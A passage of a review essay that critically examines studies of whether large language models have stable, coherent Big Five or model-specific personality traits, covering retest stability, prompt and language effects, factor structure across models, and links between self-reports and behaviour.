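Results over longer intervals vary by model. *Personality testing of large language models*, a study from the University of Novi Sad, tested seven models at two points in time and found limited stability. According to Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent than GPT-4 and Gemini. This kind of retest measures whether trait levels are stable but does not test trait structure.

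Identical answers to one prompt do not guarantee stability either. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), researchers ran established psychology studies on GPT many times and found that nearly every run gave the same answer to some questions. When they reversed the order of the answer choices, at least 90 per cent of runs still gave the same answer for two thirds of these questions, but not for the other third. The lack of variation in that third came from holding the prompt fixed. Changing the prompt can therefore produce more variation, but researchers then have to ask what that variation represents.

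### Answers that influence later answers

When all the items share one conversation, chance variation can itself create correlations. Suppose the model's answer to one item departs from its usual value by a random amount *e*₁, and its answer to a later item departs by *ce*₁ + *e*₂, where *c* measures how strongly the first answer carries over and *e*₂ is fresh noise of the same size. The correlation between the two answers across runs is

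*r* = *c* / √(1 + *c*²)

which is .45 if *c* is .5. Carry-over is plausibly strongest between items of similar meaning, such as "Is talkative" and "Is outgoing, sociable". The resulting factor would look like extraversion, although it would come from the model matching its own earlier answers, with no underlying extraversion that varies from run to run.

Researchers can measure carry-over directly by choosing the first answer themselves. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) does this with yes/no questions about 120 subjects, for example whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. The experimenters insert "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, then record the odds of "Yes" on the next. They ask each pair of questions in both orders, for 3,600 ordered pairs in total. The same design could show how much of the correlation between two personality questionnaire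 items comes from the written answer alone.

Peereboom and colleagues placed all their items in one prompt, so carry-over between answers could have produced trait-like factors in their data, but it evidently had little such effect. This makes their negative result somewhat more informative than if they had presented each item in a fresh context, where uncorrelated answers are expected.

### How far scores move when the prompt changes

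*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) presents PERSIST, the largest study of how a model's answers vary. It covers more than two million answers from 25 open-source models to the BFI-44 and a 27-item questionnaire on dark traits. The researchers put the items in 250 random orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each item. They kept the temperature at zero in most experiments, so that random word choice could not explain the differences, and mostly asked the items one by one in a continuing conversation.

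Tosato and colleagues' main measure is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same item across runs. It was lower for larger models, but remained above 0.3 on the five-point scale even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They caution that part of the drop may be a ceiling effect, since larger models also gave more extreme answers, which have less room to vary.

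The researchers also tested three other changes:

- Paraphrasing the items increased variation beyond that from reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters. In the 19 smaller ones the difference was not significant.
- Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the four large models more consistent but the smaller ones much less so.
- Letting models reason before answering generally increased variation, even though many of the models became more certain of each individual answer. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces different justifications on different runs and then follows them to different answers.

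The variation does not seem to come only from asking a machine about human experiences. Tosato and colleagues rewrote the items to suit language models, for example replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", and found no significant change in variability.

Earlier tests of item order found more stability. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) compared the original order of the Big Five Inventory with one fixed shuffle and 100 random ones in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Average openness was 4.51, 4.44 and 4.39, respectively, and none of the five traits differed significantly. *CAPE* (2025) also found stable profiles in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but large shifts in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, especially when the items for each trait were grouped together. These results differ from PERSIST's partly because the studies tested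 different models and partly because they measured stability differently. Answers to single items can change considerably while the average over many items and orders hardly changes.

In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), reversing the order of the answer options changed the scores of ChatGPT and Llama 2 on a 300-item questionnaire. The paper cites human studies in which the same reversal made no difference.

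None of these results shows whether the answers have a factor structure, but the relation between item scores and trait scores would provide a clue. If a trait has *k* items with the same standard deviation *s* across runs and an average correlation *r* after reverse-scoring, the standard deviation of the trait score is

SD(trait) = *s* √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*)

For nine items with *s* = 0.3, the trait score has a standard deviation of .10 if the items vary independently and .30 if they are perfectly correlated. The same instability in single items can therefore average out or shift the whole trait. PERSIST's 250 runs per model could be arranged as a table for factor analysis, with one row per run and one column per item. Tosato and colleagues did not do this analysis, and they list factor loadings and Cronbach's alpha among the checks still missing. Any factors found would describe how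 items shift together when the questions are reordered, so carry-over between answers would be the first explanation to rule out.

### Changing the language

Changing only the language of the test also measurably changed trait scores in a 2026 *Royal Society Open Science* study, as described in PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat each took the 60-item BFI-2 test 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat, a French chatbot, also took it in French. Thirty runs are enough to compare averages but far too few for a factor analysis of 60 items.

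The values that a model expresses in everyday conversations, which are distinct from its Big Five scores, also vary with language. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* describes an analysis by Anthropic of more than 300,000 conversations with three Claude models in May 2026. The models emphasised different values in different languages, and in Arabic they used more polite phrasing and showed more warmth.

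Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024), in *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, looked at correlations between traits as well as averages. They gave GPT-3 a ten-item Big Five test in nine languages and obtained 695 usable runs, ranging from 239 in English to 24 in Catalan. Language accounted for 61 per cent of the variance in agreeableness scores, against 14 to 32 per cent for the other traits. Average agreeableness was 6.13 out of 7 in English and about three points lower in Spanish.

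The correlations changed with the language too. Extraversion and agreeableness correlated .71 in Chinese, −.26 in Japanese and −.33 in Korean. Each figure comes from only 28 or 29 runs, few enough that a true correlation of zero would often produce values as far out as ±.3. So the Japanese and Korean results could be chance, but the Chinese one is too large for that. Differences between languages with more runs are more reliable. In 92 Spanish runs, extraversion correlated −.56 with emotional stability, and in 80 German runs it correlated −.43 with conscientiousness. Romero and colleagues interpret the differences as evidence of several unintegrated "sub-personalities". The translated items may instead have different associations in each language. The test has only two items per trait, too few to tell these explanations apart.

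Across all 695 runs, extraversion and agreeableness correlated .52. The correlation was lower within at least seven of the nine languages, since either the reported value for this pair or the highest correlation between any two traits was below .52. So some of the pooled correlation must come from differences in average scores between languages. A factor analysis of all the runs would mix those differences with the variation from run to run, even though every answer came from the same model.

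## Whether one model's traits hold together across items, tasks and situations

A model that is agreeable in anything like the human sense should give similar answers to different questions about agreeableness and favour agreeable replies when nobody is asking about its personality. Researchers can test this even though results often don't vary when a test is repeated, because the items, tasks and situations vary instead. Most models answer items about the same trait similarly, but less so when it is less obvious from the wording what the items measure. A model's Big Five scores hardly predict what it does in other tasks.

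### How far item scores follow the traits

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measure this similarity with eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in one model's item scores that is explained by which trait each item belongs to. If item *i* has the score *xᵢ* after reverse-scoring, and trait *c* has *n*_c items with the average *x̄*_c, then

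η² = Σ_c *n*_c(*x̄*_c − *x̄*)² / Σ*ᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

where *x̄* is the average of all the items. Suppose a model scores 5 and 4 on two agreeableness items and 2 and 1 on two neuroticism items. The trait averages are 4.5 and 1.5, and η² is 9/10, or .90. If the 4 and the 2 changed places, the averages would be 3.5 and 2.5, and η² would drop to .10. Even random grouping explains some variation. For *K* traits and *N* items the expected value is (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is .093 for the BFI-44.

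Song and colleagues gave the BFI-44 to eight openly available models at temperature zero, presented the answer options in both orders, and averaged the results. The average η² was .492, and seven of the eight models were clearly above chance.

| Model | η², BFI-44 | Part of the differences between traits due to neuroticism | η², replies in scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | .787 | 98% | .007 |
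| Qwen 2.5 72B | .733 | 88% | .038 |
| Qwen 3 30B | .619 | 97% | .014 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .519 | 68% | .013 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .513 | 96% | .021 |
| Qwen 3 235B | .323 | 95% | .027 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .300 | 79% | .016 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .146 | 44% | .010 |
| Expected by chance | .093 | 25% | .029 |

The third column shows what share of the numerator of η² comes from the gap between neuroticism and the other four traits combined. It is calculated from the trait averages that Song and colleagues publish. The share is at least 88 per cent in five models. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, averages 2.00 on neuroticism and between 3.88 and 5.00 on the other traits. A high η² therefore mostly means that a model rejects statements about worry and tension and accepts the more flattering statements about the other traits. A single tendency to describe itself favourably could produce this pattern.

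Eta-squared (η²) also depends on trait levels. A model that scored 4 on every item after reverse-scoring would be perfectly consistent, but its η² would be undefined because there would be no variation to explain. If its item scores varied slightly around the same average for every trait, η² would be zero. The statistic describes one profile of scores and cannot show whether the items form five factors.

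### The same traits in replies to users

Song and colleagues then looked for the traits in what models are likely to write. They used Value Portrait, which pairs each of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums with five ready-made replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close such replies were to their own thinking and filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. A reply counts as agreeable if its ratings had a correlation of at least .30 with the raters' agreeableness scores.

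The score for a reply is the log-probability that the model would write exactly that text. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the score is a sum over tokens:

log *P*(reply | query) = Σ*ₖ* log *P*(token *k* | query, earlier tokens)

If a model had a stable agreeable disposition, agreeable replies should get systematically different scores from, say, neurotic ones. The traits did not explain significantly more variation than chance in any of the eight models. The order of the five traits also changed with the measure. Rankings from the BFI-44 and the ten-item version correlated .77 on average, but rankings from the BFI-44 and the replies correlated only .26 on average, ranging from −.50 to .90 across models.

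For the Big Five, this null result is weaker than it looks. About 46 people rated each reply, so a correlation of .30 is not far outside the range of chance. If no reply were related to any trait, roughly 2 per cent of the 2,600 combinations of reply and trait, or about 55, would still pass that threshold, compared with the 228 that did. Song and colleagues also scored the replies using ratings from people whose data had not gone into the labels. The resulting η² for the Big Five was .032, not significantly different from the .018 expected by chance. So even in human judgement, the replies do not clearly separate into five traits. In the same check, personal values such as benevolence and power did show significant structure.

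Another problem is that neuroticism accounts for most of the questionnaire result but only five of the 140 scores in the scenario analysis. A gap of the same size between neuroticism and the other traits would add less than a quarter as much variance to the scenario scores as to the BFI-44. The scenario scores also depend on reply length, because each extra token makes a reply less probable. Averaging over tokens revealed no structure either, but the analysis still compares replies to different queries. Comparing the five replies to the same query would be more sensitive.

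### Items that reveal what they measure

Song and colleagues attribute the consistent questionnaire answers to the wording of the items. A statement about having "a forgiving nature" practically names agreeableness, so a model can recognise the trait and give the answer its training has made desirable. To test this, they showed seven models each item with the definition of a trait and asked whether the item measured that trait. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1, was .83 for the BFI-44 and .09 for the scenario replies. The models did no better than guessing on the replies, where so few pairings were correct that answering "yes" every time would score about .12.

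People can also see that "Is talkative" is about extraversion. A model may recognise a trait without that recognition causing its consistent answers, so Song and colleagues tested the cause by rewriting all 44 items as concrete behaviour. "Is talkative" became a description of keeping a conversation going when nobody else has anything left to say. The average η² fell from .492 to .241, with a decrease in every model. Four models remained significantly above chance, the highest being Gemma 3 4B at .532. The other four fell to between .108 and .134.

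Part of that decrease could come from the rewriting. Someone may keep a conversation going because of the subject or the company, so a concrete item depends on more than the trait, and people might answer such items less uniformly too. Giving both versions to human respondents would show how much this matters. But the average rank correlation between the questionnaire and the scenario replies rose from .26 to .46 after the rewriting, and added noise alone should have lowered it. This favours the explanation of Song and colleagues, though a ranking of five traits is a coarse measure. The rewriting also left many of the cues in place, since the models' F1 for recognising the traits fell only from .85 to .68. The remaining structure could therefore come from those cues or from a real consistency in the models.

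### Items and traits that rise and fall together

The best evidence for structure within a single model comes from a reliability check in a study mainly about behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the BFI-44 to 11 models under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt (the general instruction that precedes a conversation). For each model and trait, they calculated Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether the trait's items rise and fall together across these settings.

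| Trait | Median alpha across the models | Human alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .70 | .88 |
| Agreeableness | .69 | .79 |
| Conscientiousness | .75 | .82 |
| Neuroticism | .85 | .84 |
| Openness | .83 | .81 |

These values imply average correlations of about .2 to .4 between the items of a trait. Peereboom and colleagues, in contrast, found almost no grouping by trait in repeated runs. One likely reason for the difference is that Kocielnik and colleagues also changed the system prompt, which can shift many answers at once. GPT-4o mini was an exception, with alphas near zero for several traits because its answers hardly varied.

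The alphas do not establish five factors. The questionnaire was given as a single block, so earlier answers could influence later ones. Alpha is also calculated for one trait at a time, and a tendency to give favourable answers can inflate it, as Lin warns. A factor analysis of the same answers could show whether one such tendency or five traits explain the alphas, although 27 rows are few for 44 items.

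*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) examines how traits relate to one another before and after instruction tuning. The researchers gave six base models and their instruction-tuned versions the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They then predicted self-regulation from the five traits, separately for the base and instruction-tuned models.

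In the instruction-tuned models, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism, which mostly matches findings in people. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness had reliable effects, and these were smaller. The coefficients were 7.6 for conscientiousness and 6.6 for agreeableness, compared with 12.3 and 11.4 in the tuned models.

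Han and colleagues interpret this as a more consolidated personality profile. But each regression combines runs from six models, so the links may partly reflect differences between models. A general tendency towards favourable answers would also produce four positive links and one negative one.

Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised average agreeableness by 0.56 points on the five-point scale, while η² for the BFI-44 rose in two pairs and fell in the other two. Instruction tuning clearly changes trait levels, but its effect on how well the items of a trait hold together is less certain.

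### From self-description to behaviour

Broad traits are weak predictors of single actions even in people. Kocielnik and colleagues cite correlations that rarely exceed .20, so a model would not need a strong link between questionnaire and behaviour to be human-like. Han and colleagues looked for such links in 12 instruction-tuned models with four tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, which measures risk-taking.
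- In a test of sycophancy, the model answers a moral dilemma, sees a user disagree, and answers again.
- In a test of honesty, the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then reviews the answers and states it again.
- In a test of implicit bias, the model matches terms for social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".

Only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and behaviour were significant, and 52 per cent of these were in the direction expected from human research, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Han and colleagues also counted the directions of all associations for each model, and only Qwen 3 235B was reliably better than chance, at 82 per cent. GPT-4o reached 68 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 per cent, but their intervals included 50 per cent. One success among 12 models is not strong evidence, though the larger models tended to do better.

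The later study by Kocielnik and colleagues separates the two levels that such analyses can mix. For behaviour *y* and a questionnaire score *x* of model *m* in condition *i*, they fitted

*yₘᵢ* = β₀ + β(within) · (*xₘᵢ* − *x̄ₘ*) + β(between) · *x̄ₘ* + *eₘᵢ*

The within-model coefficient shows whether a model behaves differently in conditions where it scores higher than usual. The between-model coefficient shows whether models with higher average scores behave differently from other models. Kocielnik and colleagues standardised scores and behaviour and tested two Big Five traits per task. For comparison, they also asked about intentions specific to each task, such as turning over cards carefully in a card game. These items came from the theory of planned behaviour, in which an intention to do something specific predicts whether a person does it. In people, intentions and behaviour correlate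 at around .47.

| Task | Predictor | Within-model coefficient | Between-model coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | Neuroticism | .00 to .05 in size | .63 (*p* = .003) |
| Card game | Intention | .30 | .24 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .53 | .16 |
| Honesty | Conscientiousness | .00 to .05 in size | .68 (*p* = .16) |
| Honesty | Openness | .00 to .05 in size | .54 (*p* = .20) |
| Honesty | Intention | .51 | .13 |
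| Implicit bias | Openness | .00 to .05 in size | −.96 (*p* = .01) |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.63 | −.03 |

For the Big Five, a positive coefficient means that the relation had the direction expected from human research. All eight within-model coefficients lay between −.05 and .05, and none was significant. The coefficients between models were much larger. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game, as expected, but models with higher average openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what was expected. These estimates come from only 11 models, and standard errors from so few groups tend to be too small, so even the two significant results need replication.

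The within-model result is firmer. Pooled over the 11 models, the correlation between neuroticism and caution in the card game was .02 (95 per cent interval −.10 to .15), so even the weak relation typical of people is unlikely. Pure noise in the questionnaire scores, produced by changes in temperature and random seed, probably does not explain the near-zero correlation. If the variation were pure noise, items of one trait would not vary together, and the alphas in the same study show that they do. The shared variation may still arise while the model fills in the questionnaire and have no counterpart in the later task.

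The intentions had larger within-model coefficients, but the comparison favoured them. Each intention item mentioned a policy, such as seeking gains or avoiding losses, and the behaviour score measured how well the model followed that policy. The model also completed the questionnaire and the task in one conversation, so its stated intentions were still in its context when it acted. Even so, on the implicit-bias task, stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers.

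Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the tests in separate conversations to see how much depended on this shared context. The correlation between intention and sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07. For honesty, with attitudes towards the task as the main predictor, it fell only from .67 to .53. Qwen 3 235B, the most human-like model in the earlier study, had an average correlation of .72 in a shared conversation and −.14 in separate ones. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation, both around .65. Answers to specific questions can therefore predict a model's behaviour across conversations, depending on the model and the task. The Big Five scores did not predict behaviour in either arrangement.

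### Traits across situations and texts

Another way to study consistency is to describe many situations to a model and see whether it keeps choosing actions typical of the same trait. TRAIT, a test that Lee and colleagues published in 2025, does this with realistic situations in which a user wants advice. Each item offers answers that express high or low levels of a trait, and scores are usually based on the probability the model assigns to each answer.

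Song and colleagues count Lee and colleagues among the researchers who found that models give similar scores to items measuring the same trait. Lee and colleagues' items describe situations that differ in more than wording, so similar scores on them are better evidence of consistency than similar answers to "Is talkative" and "Is outgoing, sociable". The strength of this evidence depends on how often a model chooses the same end of the trait. If it picks the high-trait option in a share *p* of situations, its choices in two randomly drawn situations will fall at the same end with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is 82 per cent when *p* is .9, but only 52 per cent when *p* is .6. The options may also reveal which trait they express, even when the situations differ.

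A model can express more in free text than by choosing between options. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a November 2026 study in which Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff compared seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3, with 70 people. Each model answered Big Five items and open questions about, for example, its interests and its behaviour under stress. It did this ten times, in German. The models described themselves fairly consistently and rated themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people rated themselves.

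Ten people and six chatbots then judged each author's personality from the answers to the open questions. The human judges gave the models higher scores than the human authors on all the traits examined, above all emotional stability. The models' favourable profile therefore appears in their prose as well as in their questionnaire answers, which supports consistent trait levels. However, both measures are self-descriptions, and the human judges could tell human from machine authors 83 per cent of the time, so their ideas about chatbots may have influenced the ratings. Evidence that the traits themselves carry over would have to show that models that rate themselves as more extraverted than other models also sound more extraverted to the judges, and likewise for the other four traits.

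A model's apparent personality can change with its role. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* describes a study in which a trained classifier inferred personality from text in the style of social media. The models' inferred personalities differed between original posts and replies to others, whereas people's profiles stayed consistent. The classifier used Myers-Briggs types, which split each of four scales in two, so a small shift near a dividing line can change the type. The finding therefore does not translate directly into Big Five scores.

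Researchers can also change a trait and see whether behaviour follows. When Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, self-rated agreeableness rose sharply (a coefficient of 3.95), but sycophancy hardly changed (.03, *p* = .67). Cooperation seems to respond more. *How steering an AI’s personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study of three models in which agreeableness was the main trait promoting cooperation and the other traits had limited effects. Telling a model to be agreeable may come close to telling it to cooperate, which would make cooperation a less demanding test than sycophancy.

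### Changing a trait inside the model

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) changed a model's internal activity instead of its instructions. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, one typical of a high level of the trait and one of a low level. They then looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other.

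The feature they selected for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After they rewrote the sentences with different words and grammar, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature does not depend on particular phrases. The separation was weakest for openness, at 234 and 102 before the rewriting and 208 and 113 after.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model was answering. On the situations in TRAIT, this moved the model's choices towards the high or low end of the trait while its answers remained coherent. The same changes improved some aspects of its performance on SocialEval, a test of social abilities, and worsened others, in a pattern that Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with human personality research.

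Zhang and colleagues changed features inside one model and observed the effect on its choices in many situations. This is causal evidence about a single model, which Borsboom and colleagues found missing from factor analyses across respondents. However, Zhang and colleagues selected the features partly because changing them produced the right kind of behaviour, and they set the features' strength themselves. Their results show that a model can express a trait consistently when someone holds the feature at a fixed level. It remains open whether the feature stays at a characteristic level when nobody intervenes. They also searched for each of the five traits separately, so finding a feature for each does not show that a model's behaviour has five dimensions.

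## Comparing many models as if they were respondents

Researchers look for personality structure across models by giving many models the same questionnaire and treating each model as one respondent. This is the closest counterpart to an ordinary personality survey. The largest such study did not find the five human factors, and no published study appears to have recovered them from models answering as themselves. Models do differ systematically, but on other dimensions.

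### The Big Five in 244 models

Human questionnaires might fail with language models because the items make no sense for them. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) therefore first assessed the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires, meaning how well the items suit what they are supposed to describe. Items written for people fell short, while items adapted for language models could reach a sufficient level. The researchers then gave the best-performing questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

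The answers did not reproduce the five factors. Four of the five dimensions merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. If every pair among four scores correlates exactly .92, a single dimension accounts for

(1 + 3 × .92) / 4 = 94 per cent

of their variance, so a model's position on one score almost fixes its position on the other three. The Big Five are far from interchangeable in people. And because the items had passed the content check, unsuitable wording is not an obvious explanation.

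Differences between models also accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. The meaning of this figure depends on what makes up the other 97 per cent. If it were all variation from run to run, one run would say almost nothing about how a model compares with others, and even the average of 30 runs would have a reliability of only

30 × .03 / (1 + 29 × .03) = .48

If the variation in scores came mostly from a trait pattern that nearly all models share, such as high agreeableness and low neuroticism, the averages could be precise but the models would have much the same profile. A small share of variation between models does not rule out five factors, since correlations do not depend on how large the differences are. But it does mean that a shared answering habit can more easily outweigh whatever trait differences exist.

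Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. In a sample that mixes the two kinds, this shift creates correlations between traits by itself. Suppose the two groups are equally large, the traits are unrelated within each group, and tuning raises every trait by *d* standard deviations (counting neuroticism as emotional stability). Across the whole sample, any two traits then correlate

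*r* = *d*² / (*d*² + 4)

A shift of 2 standard deviations gives a correlation of .50, but a correlation of .92 would require a shift of 6.8. Tuning may therefore contribute to the merging but is unlikely to be the whole cause.

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores do not measure anything equivalent to human personality in these models. They had already argued in *LLMs Aren’t Human* (2026) that models' test answers do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality.

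### One broad dimension across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, also found that one dimension accounts for much of the difference between models. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion regulation, values, well-being and other topics. Each request contained a single item, and the main prompt did not specify whether to answer as a human or as an AI.

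The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one number per model. They extracted the first factor from the models' answers to its items, or the first principal component if there were too few models for factor analysis, and scored each model on it. This gave a table with 50 rows and 45 columns. In a principal component analysis of the table, the first three components accounted for 47.1, 12.0 and 6.8 per cent of the variance. The first component would account for about 8 per cent in a table of pure noise of the same size, so the models clearly share a broad dimension.

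This analysis could not have found the Big Five because it reduces the BFI-2's five traits to a single number, one of 45 columns, before the main analysis starts. The method also favours a general dimension. If models differ in some broad answering habit, that habit will tend to dominate the first factor of every questionnaire, and the narrower differences drop out. Plisiecki and colleagues accept this loss for simplicity.

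Their intermediate results for the BFI-2 are closer to the question but hard to use. Only 39 of the 50 models gave a valid answer to all 60 items. The first component explained 30.4 per cent of the variance in those answers, and the criterion for deciding how many dimensions to keep gave 11. But the same criterion gave 30 dimensions for the HEXACO, the most that its 31 complete sets of answers could yield, so 11 is not a credible count of traits. Plisiecki and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check whether the BFI-2 items group by trait.

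The meaning of the broad dimension is only partly clear. According to Plisiecki and colleagues, its aspects include experiential self-attribution, or how readily a model endorses statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and the tendency to give socially desirable answers. The items most strongly correlated with it include "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" (.817) and one about considering one's colleagues to be friends (.809), which has less to do with inner experience.

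A second version of the prompt, which told the models to answer as a typical human would, provides better evidence of self-attribution. Under this instruction, a model can describe an experience without claiming to have it. The models' answers differed from one another much less on some items than they had originally. Plisiecki and colleagues scored the original answers, giving more weight to the items where these differences shrank most, and the score correlated .864 with the broad dimension. Asking for typical answers could make them more uniform regardless of an item's content, but the researchers report that their result held when they checked for this.

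They also had three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, rate 300 items on six properties. In a joint analysis of 289 of these items, those about inner life were more positively associated with the dimension (a standardised coefficient of .233). Socially desirable items were more negatively associated with it, a larger effect (−.406). The six properties together explained 22.1 per cent of the variation between items in how strongly they were tied to the dimension, not 22.1 per cent of the difference between models.

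A dimension like this could make several of the Big Five merge. Neuroticism items such as "Is depressed, blue" describe inner states and are undesirable, so models at one end of the dimension should endorse them more and items about diligence or kindness less. Nobody has yet tested whether this explains the correlations that Zierahn and colleagues found.

### Five factors that are not the Big Five

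Another possibility is that models differ along several dimensions that human questionnaires don't cover. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 240 rating items about behaviour known to vary between language models, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested detail. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half the items were reverse-keyed.

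Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times at a temperature of 1, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras used the first 15 runs to explore the structure and the other 15 to confirm it, weighting the runs so that each model counted as one respondent. The analysis produced five factors and kept 100 of the 240 items.

| Factor | How a high scorer describes itself | Items | Alpha | φ between the two sets of runs | φ with model averages only |
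|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, gives structured answers | 29 | .972 | .976 | .993 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | 26 | .974 | .973 | .992 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests, is cautious | 16 | .936 | .968 | .990 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 10 | .930 | .957 | .992 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 19 | .940 | .961 | .994 |

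The main analysis included all the runs, so its factors could have reflected variation within models. To check this, Contreras averaged each model's 15 exploratory runs into one row and repeated the analysis on the resulting 25 rows (last column). The factors hardly changed, so they describe differences between models.

These values of φ are weaker evidence that the factors would appear in other models. Soto and John obtained .97 or higher for the BFI-2 by comparing two samples of different people, whereas Contreras compared runs of the same 25 models. Dropping one developer's models at a time is a stronger test, although most of the models stay the same. In 13 of the 17 repetitions, φ remained at .90 or above for every factor. But it fell to .611 for verbosity without OpenAI's four models, to .806 for guardedness without Anthropic's three, and to .839 for boldness without Google's three.

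The number of factors is also partly a choice. Parallel analysis, which keeps only dimensions stronger than those in random data of the same size, suggested 19. Contreras attributes most of these to minor method effects and instead compared solutions with five to nine factors on fit, replicability and interpretability, but none with fewer than five. Some of the final scores correlate considerably (responsiveness with boldness at −.63, deference with guardedness at −.64), so fewer factors might also have worked.

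The five-factor model fits poorly by the usual standard for the CFI, which was .528 when each item could load only on its own factor and .646 when items could load on all five. The corresponding RMSEA values, .079 and .072, fall within the range that researchers often accept. The CFI tends to drop when factors have many items, and it rose to .813 when Contreras kept only the six best items per factor. Human questionnaires do not fit simple models well either. Still, a CFI of .646 means that even the more flexible model leaves many correlations between items unexplained. Contreras bases the claim of replicability on φ instead of these fit indices.

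The models also answered the BFI-44, so their new factors can be compared with the Big Five. The largest of the 25 correlations was .53, between boldness and extraversion, and none was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With 25 models, a correlation had to reach about .59 to be significant after that correction, so these results are only weak evidence that the two sets of dimensions are unrelated. The evidence that they are not the same is much stronger. If boldness and extraversion were the same dimension, their correlation should be close to 1, but the upper end of a 95 per cent interval around .53 is only about .77.

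The BFI-44 answers also show whether items that measure the same trait in humans correlate across models. The human and within-model values in this table come from Kocielnik and colleagues.

| Trait | Alpha in people | Median alpha within one model | Alpha across 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .81 | .83 | .78 |
| Conscientiousness | .82 | .75 | .72 |
| Extraversion | .88 | .70 | .17 |
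| Agreeableness | .79 | .69 | .63 |
| Neuroticism | .84 | .85 | .80 |

Four of the five traits look fairly human by this measure. A general tendency towards favourable answers could explain this without separate factors, as it could for the alphas within one model. Extraversion fails because of its reverse-keyed items. Its forward-keyed items alone have an alpha of .93, but the models that agreed most with them did not reliably disagree with the reverse-keyed ones. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) attributes 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between 56 models to this kind of response bias, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people.

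### Self-description and rated behaviour

Contreras's factors describe how models differ in what they report about themselves. To test whether their behaviour differs in the same ways, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user messages that gave room for the behaviours in question, such as a request to explain the internet to children or a question about when the Roman Empire fell. Each model answered each message five times, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on all five factors, and each of three language models rated every reply except those from its own developer's models.

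| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Model and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .31 |

Self-reports correlated only .09 with human ratings on average (95 per cent interval −.07 to .18). Noise in the ratings lowers these correlations, since two measures with reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂ cannot be expected to correlate above √(*r*₁*r*₂). For verbosity, the observed correlation of .40 is quite close to this ceiling, which is .56. The correlation for guardedness is slightly negative, even though that trait has the most reliable ratings and a ceiling of .78. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, rated itself 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but human raters rated it slightly more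 guarded than average.

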